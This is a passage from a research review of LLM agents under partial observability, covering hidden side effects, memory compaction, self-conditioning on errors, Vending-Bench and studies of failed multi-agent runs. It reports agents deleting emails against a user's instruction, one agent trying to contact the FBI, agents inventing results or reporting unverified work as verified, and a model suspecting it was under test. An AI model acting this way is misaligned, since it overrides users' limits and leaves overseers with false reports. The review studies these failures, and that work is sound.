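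Cautious planners also called the model more often, making 6.6 calls per problem on the longest routes, compared with 5.2 for assuming planners. The 1.4 extra calls avoided about 4.2 failed attempts, so caution was worthwhile if a failure was worse than a third of an extra call. Some of the assuming planners also received accurate statistics about the building, such as an 83 percent chance that room 3 lies immediately west of room 8. These planners made 3.9 calls on the longest routes and failed 2.9 times. Compared with them, caution was worthwhile only if a failure was worse than about one extra call, and in most business software a wrong action is far worse than that.

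The agents treated these statistics almost as facts. This may have been reasonable, since betting on the most likely map is sensible when a wrong guess does so little harm. Huang and colleagues also tested agents that write a formal description of the building and leave the route to a conventional planning program. When Gemini-3-Flash received the statistics in this setup, its failures from contradicting connections it already knew about rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. In some of these cases it put a likely connection back into the map after seeing that it was absent. This was a clearer error, because under Bayes' rule a reliable observation that a connection is absent overrides any earlier statistic.

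The cautious version of this method avoids guesses, but that doesn't help when the agent loses track of what it already knows. With DeepSeek-Flash, this version failed 1.6 times per problem, almost always because the model still recorded the agent as being in the starting room after it had moved. In a second test, on a household task, cautious agents that wrote formal descriptions failed more often on average than those that made assumptions.

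Huang and colleagues gave the statistics only to the agents that made assumptions, so they did not test an agent that uses a likely guess to decide where to look first but checks that guess before relying on it. That combination is the best strategy in the Tiger problem.

### Do agents fail more on larger maps?

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested agents in a harsher game. The agent has to collect three keys and leave by a door, but it sees only the five-by-five cells around it. Some tiles follow unexplained rules, and others reveal their contents only if the agent spends energy to measure them. The agent can also spend energy to see further for one step. Each model played 50 games at each map size.

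| Model | 6×6 map | 8×8 map | 10×10 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Every model did worse on the largest map than on the smallest, and the average for the four stronger models fell from 45 to about 32 percent. Most of that drop came between the 6×6 and 8×8 maps. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro did better on the largest map than on the middle one, although Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe a steady decline for all of these models. With 50 games per figure, each percentage could easily be off by more than ten points, so both rises could be due to chance.

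The main results cannot separate the effect of the agent's limited view from other causes of failure. The window holds 25 cells, which is 69 percent of the smallest map but only 25 percent of the largest. A larger map also means a longer walk, during which the agent met misread tiles, failed moves, spreading hazards, rule changes every 25 steps and forced relocation every 50.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied some of the difficulties one at a time, with the others switched off, but played only five games for each setting. Some results look strange. For example, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it to another place every ten steps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the moves acted as free exploration, but chance is at least as good an explanation, since three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 percent. None of these tests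 varied the size of the window, so the study doesn't show how much the limited view itself hurts performance.

The four stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring early and then mostly moved. GPT-5 mini did the most early checking, and its wins took the fewest steps of the four at every map size. Qwen3 rarely checked anything, spent much of its energy trying out unexplained tiles, and won one game in 150. This fits the lesson of the Tiger problem, although Qwen3 was also the weakest model in other ways and might have lost even with better habits.

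### Side effects that the reply leaves out

In these games, the hidden facts are there from the start, and the agent can usually find them by looking. In business software, the agent's own actions can create new hidden facts, since they may trigger workflows that change other records without the agent seeing it. In one example from *World of Workflows*, a single update to an incident record caused 88 recorded changes across four tables.

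This can make a later step go wrong. For example, one rule in that benchmark bars the transfer of any asset worth more than $10,000 to a person who already has more than two. Suppose a hidden workflow also adds 20 percent to the cost of every new asset, and an agent has to register a laptop at $9,000 and give it to Dana.

| Step | The agent's view | The database |
|---|---|---|
| Register the laptop at $9,000 | The reply confirms the new record | The stored cost is $10,800 |
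| Look up Dana's assets | Dana has three, but the laptop costs less than $10,000, so the transfer is allowed | The transfer is forbidden |
| Transfer the laptop | The reply confirms the transfer | The transfer has broken the rule |

Each decision was correct given what the agent believed, and each call succeeded. The agent went wrong by assuming that the value it sent was the value the system stored. Reading the record back after the first step would have shown the higher cost. If a read takes one unit of effort and fixing a broken rule takes 200, the read is worthwhile whenever the chance of a silent change is above 0.5 percent.

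That calculation assumes the agent knows which record to read. Here the change was in the record it had just written, but a workflow may instead alter the user's clearance or remove a different asset. Rereading everything after every update would take up most of the agent's time, so it needs some knowledge of the system's rules to know where to look.

*World of Workflows* measured how much worse agents perform without that knowledge. Agents attempted 50 tasks, averaging 13 steps each, and received either the ordinary replies or those replies plus a log of the database changes each action caused. The paper reports how often they reached the goal, and how often they did so without breaking a rule.

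| Model | Goal reached, replies only | Goal reached, with log | No rule broken, replies only | No rule broken, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

With replies only, GPT-5.1 reached the goal in 11 tasks but broke a rule in 10 of them. A test that checked only the goal would have counted all 11 as successes. The benchmark also tested whether three models could predict every change that a series of actions would cause, including side effects. They did so only 5 to 9 percent of the time.

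### Learning the hidden rules

If agents fail because they don't know the system's rules, teaching them the rules should help. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that learns these rules from experience. After a practice run, a model looks for values that changed without explanation and proposes an earlier action as the cause. A second model tests this idea by taking further actions in a fresh copy of the environment, and the harness stores the rule only if the evidence supports it.

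These tests sometimes corrected a plausible mistake. In one case, the system appeared to raise the cost of assets that cost more than $10,000. Tests with cheaper assets showed that the system changed the cost whenever someone created a record, whatever the asset's original cost. Across four models, the harness ran 64 such tests, of which 50 confirmed the first guess, eight led to a revised rule and six were inconclusive. Gao and colleagues compared the 54 stored facts with the system's actual workflows and found 49 fully correct and five partly correct.

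On 20 tasks from *World of Workflows*, a plain agent completed 20 to 35 percent safely, depending on the model. With the full harness and its learned rules, the range was 65 to 80 percent. The harness also tracks the state of each record and uses ordinary code to block forbidden actions, but the learned rules appear to account for most of the gain. With GLM-5.3-Flash, removing them cut safe completion from 75 to 40 percent, while removing the record tracking cut it to 65 and removing the code check to 70. Blocking forbidden actions when the agent doesn't know the hidden rules could even make it less useful. With the harness but no learned rules, GPT-5.6-Terra stopped breaking rules, but its task completion fell from 55 to 35 percent.

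These effects are large, but the test is small enough that each task is worth five percentage points. The test tasks were also new variants of the ten task types the harness had practised on, so it had already encountered the relevant workflows. The harness learned by experimenting in spare copies of the system. A company may have no such copy, or its copy may have different workflows from the live system.

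*Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* proposes having the agent read the system's configuration while it works and look up the relevant rules. Where administrators can change the rules, this should be more robust than training a model on the system's past behaviour. The agent needs permission to read the configuration, and it must recognise which of several thousand rules its next action will trigger.

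### Missing information or unused information?

In the Alex Turner run, the agent received evidence of its mistake and didn't use it. The change logs in *World of Workflows* help separate such failures from those caused by missing information, since they put much of that information directly into the context. With the logs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without breaking a rule rose from 4 to 30 percent, so missing information explains a good part of its failures. But it still failed or broke a rule on the other 70 percent.

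The log's limits help explain some of those remaining failures. The log shows what an action changed but not the rule behind the change, so an agent may first learn of a problem from a violation that has already happened. The logs were also long, and *World of Workflows* reports that agents often lost track of the current values among so many updates. Other failures are hard to attribute to a limited view. Agents generally did not try to undo a violation after it appeared in the log, and no model correctly identified a task that the rules made impossible, although the instructions said to report such tasks.

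Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for the same gap inside the model. They studied three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, first on a five-by-five grid where the agent sees only the four cells next to it. The prompt records everything the agent has seen. They defined the best move as the one with the shortest remaining route on the map seen so far, counting unseen cells as free, so an agent could always find it from information it already had.

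The models chose a worse move in 36 to 59 percent of the situations tested. Many also moved in loops. The smallest model repeated a back-and-forth pattern in 81 percent of its games and reached the goal in only 13 percent.

To test whether the models had failed to work out the better move, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates each move's value from the numbers inside the network. In 34 to 58 percent of situations, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a different one. The model was right and the probe wrong in less than 2 percent. In a simulated online shop, where the models chose between products, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40 to 44 percent of cases, and the reverse was true in 8 to 13 percent.

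The result may partly reflect the probe's own training. It learned from 1,200 maps labelled with the right answers, so it could have picked up a skill that the model lacks. However, the probe also did well when the agent had to go round an obstacle, where simply heading for the goal gives the wrong answer. Altering the network's activity in a way linked to the value of each move also raised the smallest model's success from 14 to 30 percent, and the largest model's from 59 to 68 percent. But those trials used the probe to select which move to favour, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model had reached the right conclusion by itself. Altering the activity along the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect, which suggests that information can be present in a network without driving its choices.

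The behavioural result, which does not depend on the probe, is that these models often made a poor move when their context contained everything they needed to find a better one. All three models are small by current standards. Stronger models may have less of this problem, but the results from *World of Workflows* suggest that it was not confined to small models.

A developer can test whether missing information caused a failure, without looking inside the network, by adding the missing fact to the context and rerunning the failed step several times. If the agent now succeeds, it needs a better way to find such facts, such as reading the state back after every important update. If it still fails, showing it more of the environment will lengthen its context without fixing the mistake.

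## What goes wrong as the agent's memory grows?

Every fact an agent receives and every mistake it makes adds text that the model has to read at later steps. After a few hundred steps, most of the agent's information comes from this record. Parts of it will be missing or out of date, and some of its statements may never have been true.

Suppose an agent runs a small shop and orders 60 cans of cola. The supplier replies by email that the cans will arrive on 12 June if the payment clears by 9 June. The table shows what happens to this fact in the agent's memory.

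| Stage | What can go wrong | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The tool shortens the text, or the agent reads only part of it | The agent sees the date but not the condition |
| Placed in context | The model overlooks the text or confuses it with something similar | The agent mixes up this order with last month's |
| Summarised | The summary keeps the gist and drops a detail | "60 cans arriving on 12 June" |
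| Stored | The agent saves a conclusion without the evidence for it | "60 cans in stock" |
| Retrieved | The search misses the note or returns an old version | The agent orders again, or relies on a count from before the weekend's sales |
| Acted on | The agent treats the note as current and writes new notes based on it | The agent tells a helper to load cans that never came |

Ordinary design choices cause several of these problems. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), a study of ten models, used a harness that cuts tool results off at 4,000 characters, so a condition at the end of a long email might never reach the model. Many memory systems search for notes by similarity of meaning. A stock count from May and one from June are about equally similar to the question "How many cans do we have?", so a search that ignores dates may return either.

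When the agent acts, the note "60 cans in stock" reads the same whether the agent counted the cans or misread an email. It includes neither the email nor the date, so nothing in it would make the model doubt it. If the agent has since based a sales plan and a price list on the note, those records look like independent confirmation.

A wrong note can also keep the agent from discovering the error. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, call this self-reinforcing error and give the example of an online service that times out several times because it is briefly overloaded. The agent records that the service has failed and avoids it from then on, so it never receives the successful reply that would correct the note.

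### The running-sum experiment

The best-controlled evidence on how a growing record affects a model comes from an arithmetic task that Sinha and colleagues designed to separate carrying out a plan from making one. The task needs no outside knowledge, because the prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. It needs no planning either, because each turn gives the model the next word to process. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words stand for 12 and −30, the correct replies are 12 and −18.

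Sinha and colleagues gave this task to four Qwen3 models and three Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without showing any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although the small models were already nearly as accurate on a single turn.

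The first turn is easier than the others, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. In separate tests, models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers over long runs with almost no errors. They became less accurate when they had to keep a running total, and did worst when they also had to look up numbers. The difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of a changing value while doing something else.

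Turn accuracy also kept falling as runs went on, even though, like step accuracy, it does not count an early mistake against later turns. Models may get worse as the context grows, whatever it contains (long-context degradation), or they may make more mistakes because they can see their earlier ones (self-conditioning). The context and the number of mistakes grow together in an ordinary run, so we can't tell from it which one causes the decline.

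Sinha and colleagues edited the history to separate the effect of its length from the effect of earlier mistakes. They replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history is fully correct, earlier mistakes can't explain any drop in accuracy since the start. Histories with different error rates are equally long, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the errors.

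Models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the whole history was correct, and their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Larger size helped only with the first problem. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but still became less accurate when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the second problem arises because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text. After a list of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

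With their reasoning mode on, however, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Asking ordinary models to write out their working did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, as the harness does, may help.

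The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they were presumably adding up the numbers again from the beginning. They could do this because every word and number was still in the context. But an agent whose harness has discarded the supplier's email must either trust its note or ask the supplier again.

A separate test measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the model scores are out of date. The method of editing the history remains useful because it can be applied to any new model.

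### What does self-conditioning explain?

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the effect with a simple formula. Let q be the chance of an error when everything in the context is correct, and let c measure how much earlier errors raise that chance. If the effect of each error is constant and never wears off, the chance of an error at step t is approximately

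qₜ = q(1 + c)^(t − 1)

The paper does not fit this formula to data, so the formula shows only how such an effect would behave. With q at 1 percent and c at 0.02, the chance of an error rises from 1 percent at the first step to about 7 percent at step 100. The agent averages about three errors over the 100 steps, compared with one if earlier errors had no effect.

Self-conditioning doesn't make a perfect run less likely, because the agent's context contains no mistakes to influence it until it makes its first one. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37 percent. For the same reason, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B so often made its first mistake within 15 turns.

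Self-conditioning matters after the first mistake, so it matters most for agents that are meant to notice their errors and recover. Under the same assumptions, an error at step 1 leads to about six more by step 100, while an error at step 50 leads to fewer than two. Catching a mistake early and removing it from the context therefore prevents many more errors than catching it late.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for signs of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that about 20 percent of failures in GAIA (research questions), 33 percent in WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. This is much weaker evidence than the edited histories, because an agent that repeats a failed search may be copying its earlier behaviour or may not know what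 else to try.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Later work suggests that the good result for reasoning models may not extend far beyond running totals. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the context. Performance dropped by 10 to 20 percent, and the new errors were similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. Neither external feedback nor a successful check by the model itself removed the effect. Some models got worse each time they revised their own work.

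The difference may lie in how much of an earlier mistake the model can reuse. A wrong total from turn 40 is little help in working out the total at turn 41, so a model that reasons can ignore it, but a failed solution contains a whole line of argument that the model can follow again. An agent fixing a program faces the second, harder case, because its context is full of failed attempts at the problem it is still trying to solve.

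*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also found that reasoning models were more accurate than ordinary ones, but both did worse when more of their earlier output was wrong. This pattern held for most tasks, though it was weaker when models wrote code. Unlike the edited histories, this comparison used the answers as the models wrote them, so some of the pattern would appear even if earlier errors had no effect on later answers, because a hard problem produces mistakes both early and late.

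There is also evidence that a past mistake can help. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76 percent of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5 percent of those of a different type. A mistake followed by its correction may show the agent what to do next time. But some types of error are easier to fix than others, so an agent that has just fixed an easy one will probably fix the next one like it anyway. The study doesn't compare these agents with agents whose contexts were free of errors, so its results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues.

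Sinha and colleagues had mixed results when they asked models to check their own work. The Gemma models improved at first, then filled their contexts with checks and did worse. The reasoning models often made mistakes in the checks themselves. Self-checking may fail partly because the model is reviewing its own text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites Tsui's finding that models fail to correct errors in their own output but correct identical errors presented as someone else's. The paper therefore proposes reviewing the work in a new session, where the model sees the result without the conversation that produced it.

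### What summarising leaves out

If old mistakes do harm, the harness could delete old text. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B by keeping only the most recent turns, and accuracy rose as they kept fewer turns. This works for a running total because the latest total includes everything before it, but it would not work for the shop, where the agent may need an email from three weeks ago.

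Most harnesses therefore compromise by replacing the older part of the context with a summary when the context is nearly full. Developers call this *compaction*. The summary has to preserve whatever the agent will need later, but it is written before it is clear what that will be.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether instructions that limit the agent's later behaviour, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", survive compaction. In an inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it. Across the summarising methods they tested, only 17 percent of such instructions survived on average.

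These instructions may be easy to lose because they have little to do with the work in progress. A summary of an afternoon spent sorting emails will naturally cover which emails the agent has sorted and which remain. A lost instruction is also harder to recover than a lost fact. If the summary leaves out the number of cans, the agent can count them again, but nothing in the inbox shows that its owner wanted to approve deletions, so the agent has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

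A widely discussed incident followed the same pattern. A user named Yue had told an agent not to act on an inbox without approval, and the agent then binned or archived hundreds of emails. Accounts of the incident blame compaction for dropping the instruction. When Yue challenged it afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This shows only that the rule was in the context when the agent replied, not that the agent could read it when it moved the emails, so the reply doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed deliberately.

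Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose extracting these instructions, storing them separately and adding them back to the context after each compaction. More than 90 percent of the instructions then survived in all three settings they tested, but 90 percent is still too low for a rule that must never fail. The harness could instead block email deletion until the user confirms, which would enforce the rule even if the summary omitted it.

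### Storing more than one conclusion

Storing information outside the context protects it from compaction, but the agent still has to decide what to store. Liao and colleagues argue that the usual mistake is to store a single conclusion. Their system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions with a confidence for each. After the timeouts, it might record that the service may have failed or may be limiting requests. When the agent next looks up the service, it sees both possibilities and has a reason to try again.

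When new evidence supports a stored conclusion, BeliefMem raises the old confidence p to

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

where Δ is the strength of the new evidence, as estimated by a language model, and p′ can't exceed 0.99. An entry that starts at 0.7 rises to 0.91 after one more observation of strength 0.7, and to 0.97 after another. If an observation supports a competing conclusion, the confidence drops to 0.25, however high it was before.

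These numbers are not a proper Bayesian belief. They don't have to add up to 1, so two incompatible explanations can both have a confidence of 0.9. The formula also treats every observation as independent, so BeliefMem would count three timeouts during one brief outage as three pieces of evidence rather than one.

Liao and colleagues tested the system on 274 household tasks in ALFWorld, using the model Qwen3-Next-80B. They built the memory beforehand from 1,500 expert runs on other tasks of the same types, then removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

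| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory | 22% |
| BeliefMem, keeping only the likeliest conclusion | 29% |
| BeliefMem, keeping all conclusions but hiding the confidences | 52% |
| Full BeliefMem | 60% |

When the agent kept only the likeliest conclusion, its success rate fell by more than half, mostly because it had discarded the alternatives. An agent that saw several conclusions with no indication of which was likelier still completed 52 percent of tasks, so showing how likely each one was added only about eight percentage points.

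The comparison probably exaggerates how much storing a single conclusion hurts performance in general. ReadAgent, an older system that stores short gists and no probabilities, completed 54 percent of the same tasks, and with only 274 tasks, its six-point gap to BeliefMem could be due to chance. Several other conventional systems completed 34 to 40 percent, also well above the reduced BeliefMem. Removing a central part from a system designed around it can hurt performance more than building a system without that part.

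More memory sometimes lowered success. Doubling the number of expert runs to 3,000 raised success in familiar rooms from 59 to 64 percent but lowered it in unfamiliar ones from 61 to 54 percent. MemoryOS, an established system, completed 19 percent of tasks, slightly fewer than the agent with no memory.

### Why did a notebook help none of ten models?

Khanal and colleagues tested a simpler kind of memory. Their agent could save notes during a task, and the harness inserted all of them into the prompt at every later step. Ten open models attempted the same tasks with and without this memory. On tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, the score, from 0 to 1, was the share of the work completed correctly, weighted by importance.

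No model did better with the notebook. Kimi K2.5 lost 0.14, Mistral 24B lost 0.13, two other models lost 0.08 and 0.06, and the remaining six changed by 0.03 or less. Khanal and colleagues count six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but two of the six lost only 0.03, the same as one of the models they count as unaffected. It is safer to conclude that the notebook clearly harmed four models and made little difference to the others.

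Khanal and colleagues attribute the losses to the steps and tokens that notes used up. Each note took one of the agent's 70 available steps, and the harness resent the note at every later step. A 100-token note written at step 10 of a 60-step run adds 5,000 tokens to the total input, which the harness capped at 120,000. They did not test this explanation separately, for example by raising the limits.

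This result is consistent with the one for BeliefMem, because the two memories gave their agents different information. BeliefMem supplied lessons from 1,500 successful runs that the agent had never seen, and Liao and colleagues compared it with an agent that saw only its current observation. The notebook was empty at the start of each task, and the agent could already read the history of its run, so most of what the agent wrote down was information it already had.

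A memory is worth the steps and tokens it uses when it contains something useful that the context does not. The same notebook might have helped after a compaction, or when an agent resumed a task in a new session. A developer can test whether a memory helps by running the agent with and without it under the same limits on steps and tokens. The comparison should also include an agent that keeps its ordinary history, because almost any memory looks useful when compared with no memory at all.

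### A vending machine and the FBI

Simple decisions can go badly wrong when an agent has to make them for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on managing a simulated vending machine. An agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders goods by email, sets prices, and sends a sub-agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. At each step, the model sees the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It can also save information in a notebook and two databases. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

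The best model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with cash and inventory worth $2,218 on average. The one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended.

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed its orders had arrived when they hadn't, and the sub-agent reported errors when it tried to load the missing goods. The agent also wrongly assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual rule was ten days without paying the $2 fee. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that it was closing the business. When the fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

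Much of this follows from the agent's false beliefs. If the business had closed, a continuing daily charge would have been suspicious. The charge was also good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent interpreted it in light of what it already believed. Checking the stock before sending the sub-agent would have taken one step and exposed the original mistake.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether runs tended to go wrong around the time the context filled up. They found no clear relationship and concluded that memory limits were not the cause. Their result counts against a sudden breakdown at that point, but forgetting could still cause a failure at almost any later point in the run. Once the context is full, each new message pushes out an old one, and the agent may not need the lost information until weeks later.

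The agents' stored notes could have made up for this, but Sonnet hardly used them. It wrote a long summary of sales and stock in its notebook every day and never read the summaries back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may still have helped the model think, but it couldn't use the stored facts to correct mistakes without retrieving them.

Current models do far better. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. The table gives averages over five or six runs, rounded to the nearest $100. The figures come from the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page and from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

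| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the best model's result. Nobody has published a human run that earned that much.

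The score depends on much more than memory, so the gap doesn't show that models still lose track of their businesses. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had earned less than the older Opus 4.7, and linked this to Anthropic's removal of some training in business skills. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), citing a post by Andon Labs, reports that the model recalled details of the original Vending-Bench paper and suspected that its suppliers and customers were part of a test. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices.

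An average balance also doesn't show the kind of collapse that made the original benchmark well known. An agent that ends the year with $9,000 may have overpaid its suppliers throughout, or it may have traded well until it forgot an order in October. Telling these cases apart requires finding the first bad decision in the log and checking whether the fact the agent needed was still in its context.

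## Where do fatal errors begin, and why are they not caught?

The first bad decision in a run can be hard to find, because a decision may be sensible on its own and still clash with a later one. Suppose an agent is organising a conference. At step 4 it pays for the cheapest hall, which is available only on a Friday. At step 30 it learns that the main speaker can come only on a Thursday. The hall was a reasonable choice when the agent made it, but by step 30 the invitations and hotel bookings depend on that Friday.

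Decisions can conflict only when they affect one another. An agent that answers ten unrelated emails has ten chances to make a mistake, and it can judge each answer as it writes it. If ten decisions all affect one another, there are also 45 pairs that may conflict. The number of pairs among n decisions is n(n − 1)/2, so a hundred decisions have 4,950. If each pair had an independent 1 percent chance of conflict, ten decisions would all be compatible 64 percent of the time, and a hundred almost never would.

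Real tasks are rarely that bad, because most pairs of decisions are unrelated. If each decision can conflict with only three earlier ones, a hundred decisions have 294 pairs that could conflict, and the number grows in proportion to the length of the task. But even a few conflicts can do a lot of damage when they involve an early decision that the agent has since built on.

### Early mistakes with nothing hidden

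*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested whether agents make such choices even when they can see everything that matters. The agents answered questions using a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links such as "born in" connect people, places and things. An agent starts at something named in the question and follows one link at a time towards the answer. Every move has a predictable result, and every graph contains at least one route to the answer.

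The researchers identified traps among the possible first moves. A trap is a link that looks highly relevant to the question but leads to a part of the graph where the answer is much further away or unreachable. Every question also had a safe first move. The table compares four ways of choosing a move.

| How the agent chooses | Took a trap first | Average step of first mistake | Reached the answer after a mistake |
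|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next move | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Keep the eight best-looking partial routes | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Look two moves ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates many continuations, scores whole routes, makes one move and then plans again. All the methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all failed when the forced first move was a trap. Agents can therefore make early mistakes that they rarely recover from even when no state is hidden.

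The first mistake comes at step 1.6 on average, which is less surprising given that most of the questions need only one to four moves. The study also counts any departure from the best route as a mistake, even a harmless detour. The low recovery rate is stronger evidence, although the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and now old.

The paper also proves that choosing the best-looking move can fail badly. If a rule ranks option A above option B based only on the current move, an opponent can put the whole reward one move after B, and an agent following the rule gets no reward. Keeping more candidates doesn't help, because the opponent can add more decoys than the agent can keep. Looking one move further ahead solves this case, but the opponent can then put the reward just beyond that limit.

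These proofs show that the failure is possible, not that it is common. They also apply only to agents that ignore consequences, whereas a model that reasons before acting can write out what each option would lead to. On 200 household tasks in ALFWorld, a model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4 percent, while an agent using FLARE completed 77.8 percent. Looking ahead helps, but it does not seem to require a separate search program.

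### Ninety-five failed runs

Most agents work in messier settings than a knowledge graph. Two public collections contain logs of their failures. *Who&When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering research questions. In 58 runs, the team is Magentic-One, whose orchestrator directs specialists such as a web surfer and a coder. In the other 126, a manager called CaptainAgent assembles a new group of experts for each question. People marked which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step the decisive mistake occurred. *MAST* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types, such as repeating steps or checking work incorrectly, and includes its own logs.

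Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 88 failures from *Who&When* and seven from the *MAST* logs. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the final failure. In the *Who&When* runs, this fault occurred at a median of 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run's length.

In 42 percent of the 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information. In another 26 percent, an agent invented something, such as a search result or a check it never ran, and in 11 percent it misread or dropped an observation. Faulty tools, garbled handoffs and defective instructions accounted for nearly all the rest.

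In 68 runs (72 percent), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only seven. In 60 of the 68 (88 percent), agents had the evidence and did nothing about it. They mentioned it and carried on in 19 of those runs, and in the other 41 an agent had it in its input but never mentioned it. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

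An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the agents attempted a response in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent soon fell into the same loop in a different form. In 56 runs, restoring an earlier state would not have helped, because the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or instructions again.

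Every run in the sample failed. If an agent had used the evidence to correct its belief, its run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The 88 percent therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, and the absence of any full repair is unsurprising. The 72 percent is more informative, because it shows that a lack of necessary information in the log did not cause most of these failures.

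The study has other limits. Claude did all the annotation, and no person has yet checked a sample of it, though the human labels in *Who&When* provide a partial check. The step Claude marked was within one step of the human label in 59 percent of runs, but it was earlier in 37 of the 88 runs and later in 11. Many of the runs were also short. The CaptainAgent runs had a median of nine steps, and a fault 18 percent of the way through a nine-step run entered at about the second step. In 92 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about agents that send emails or change company records.

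Claude also estimated which safeguards could have caught each error. An independent checker that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74 percent of runs, and a written statement of the task and its limits in 67 percent. Claude based these estimates on the logs, and Wang, Wen and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with the safeguards in place.

### The answer that no agent gave

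Wang, Wen and colleagues noticed that many Magentic-One logs ended the same way. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the orchestrator crashed, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A text search of the whole collection, which does not depend on Claude's judgement, found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45 percent) and in none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. Of the 26 runs that crashed, 25 ended with such an answer.

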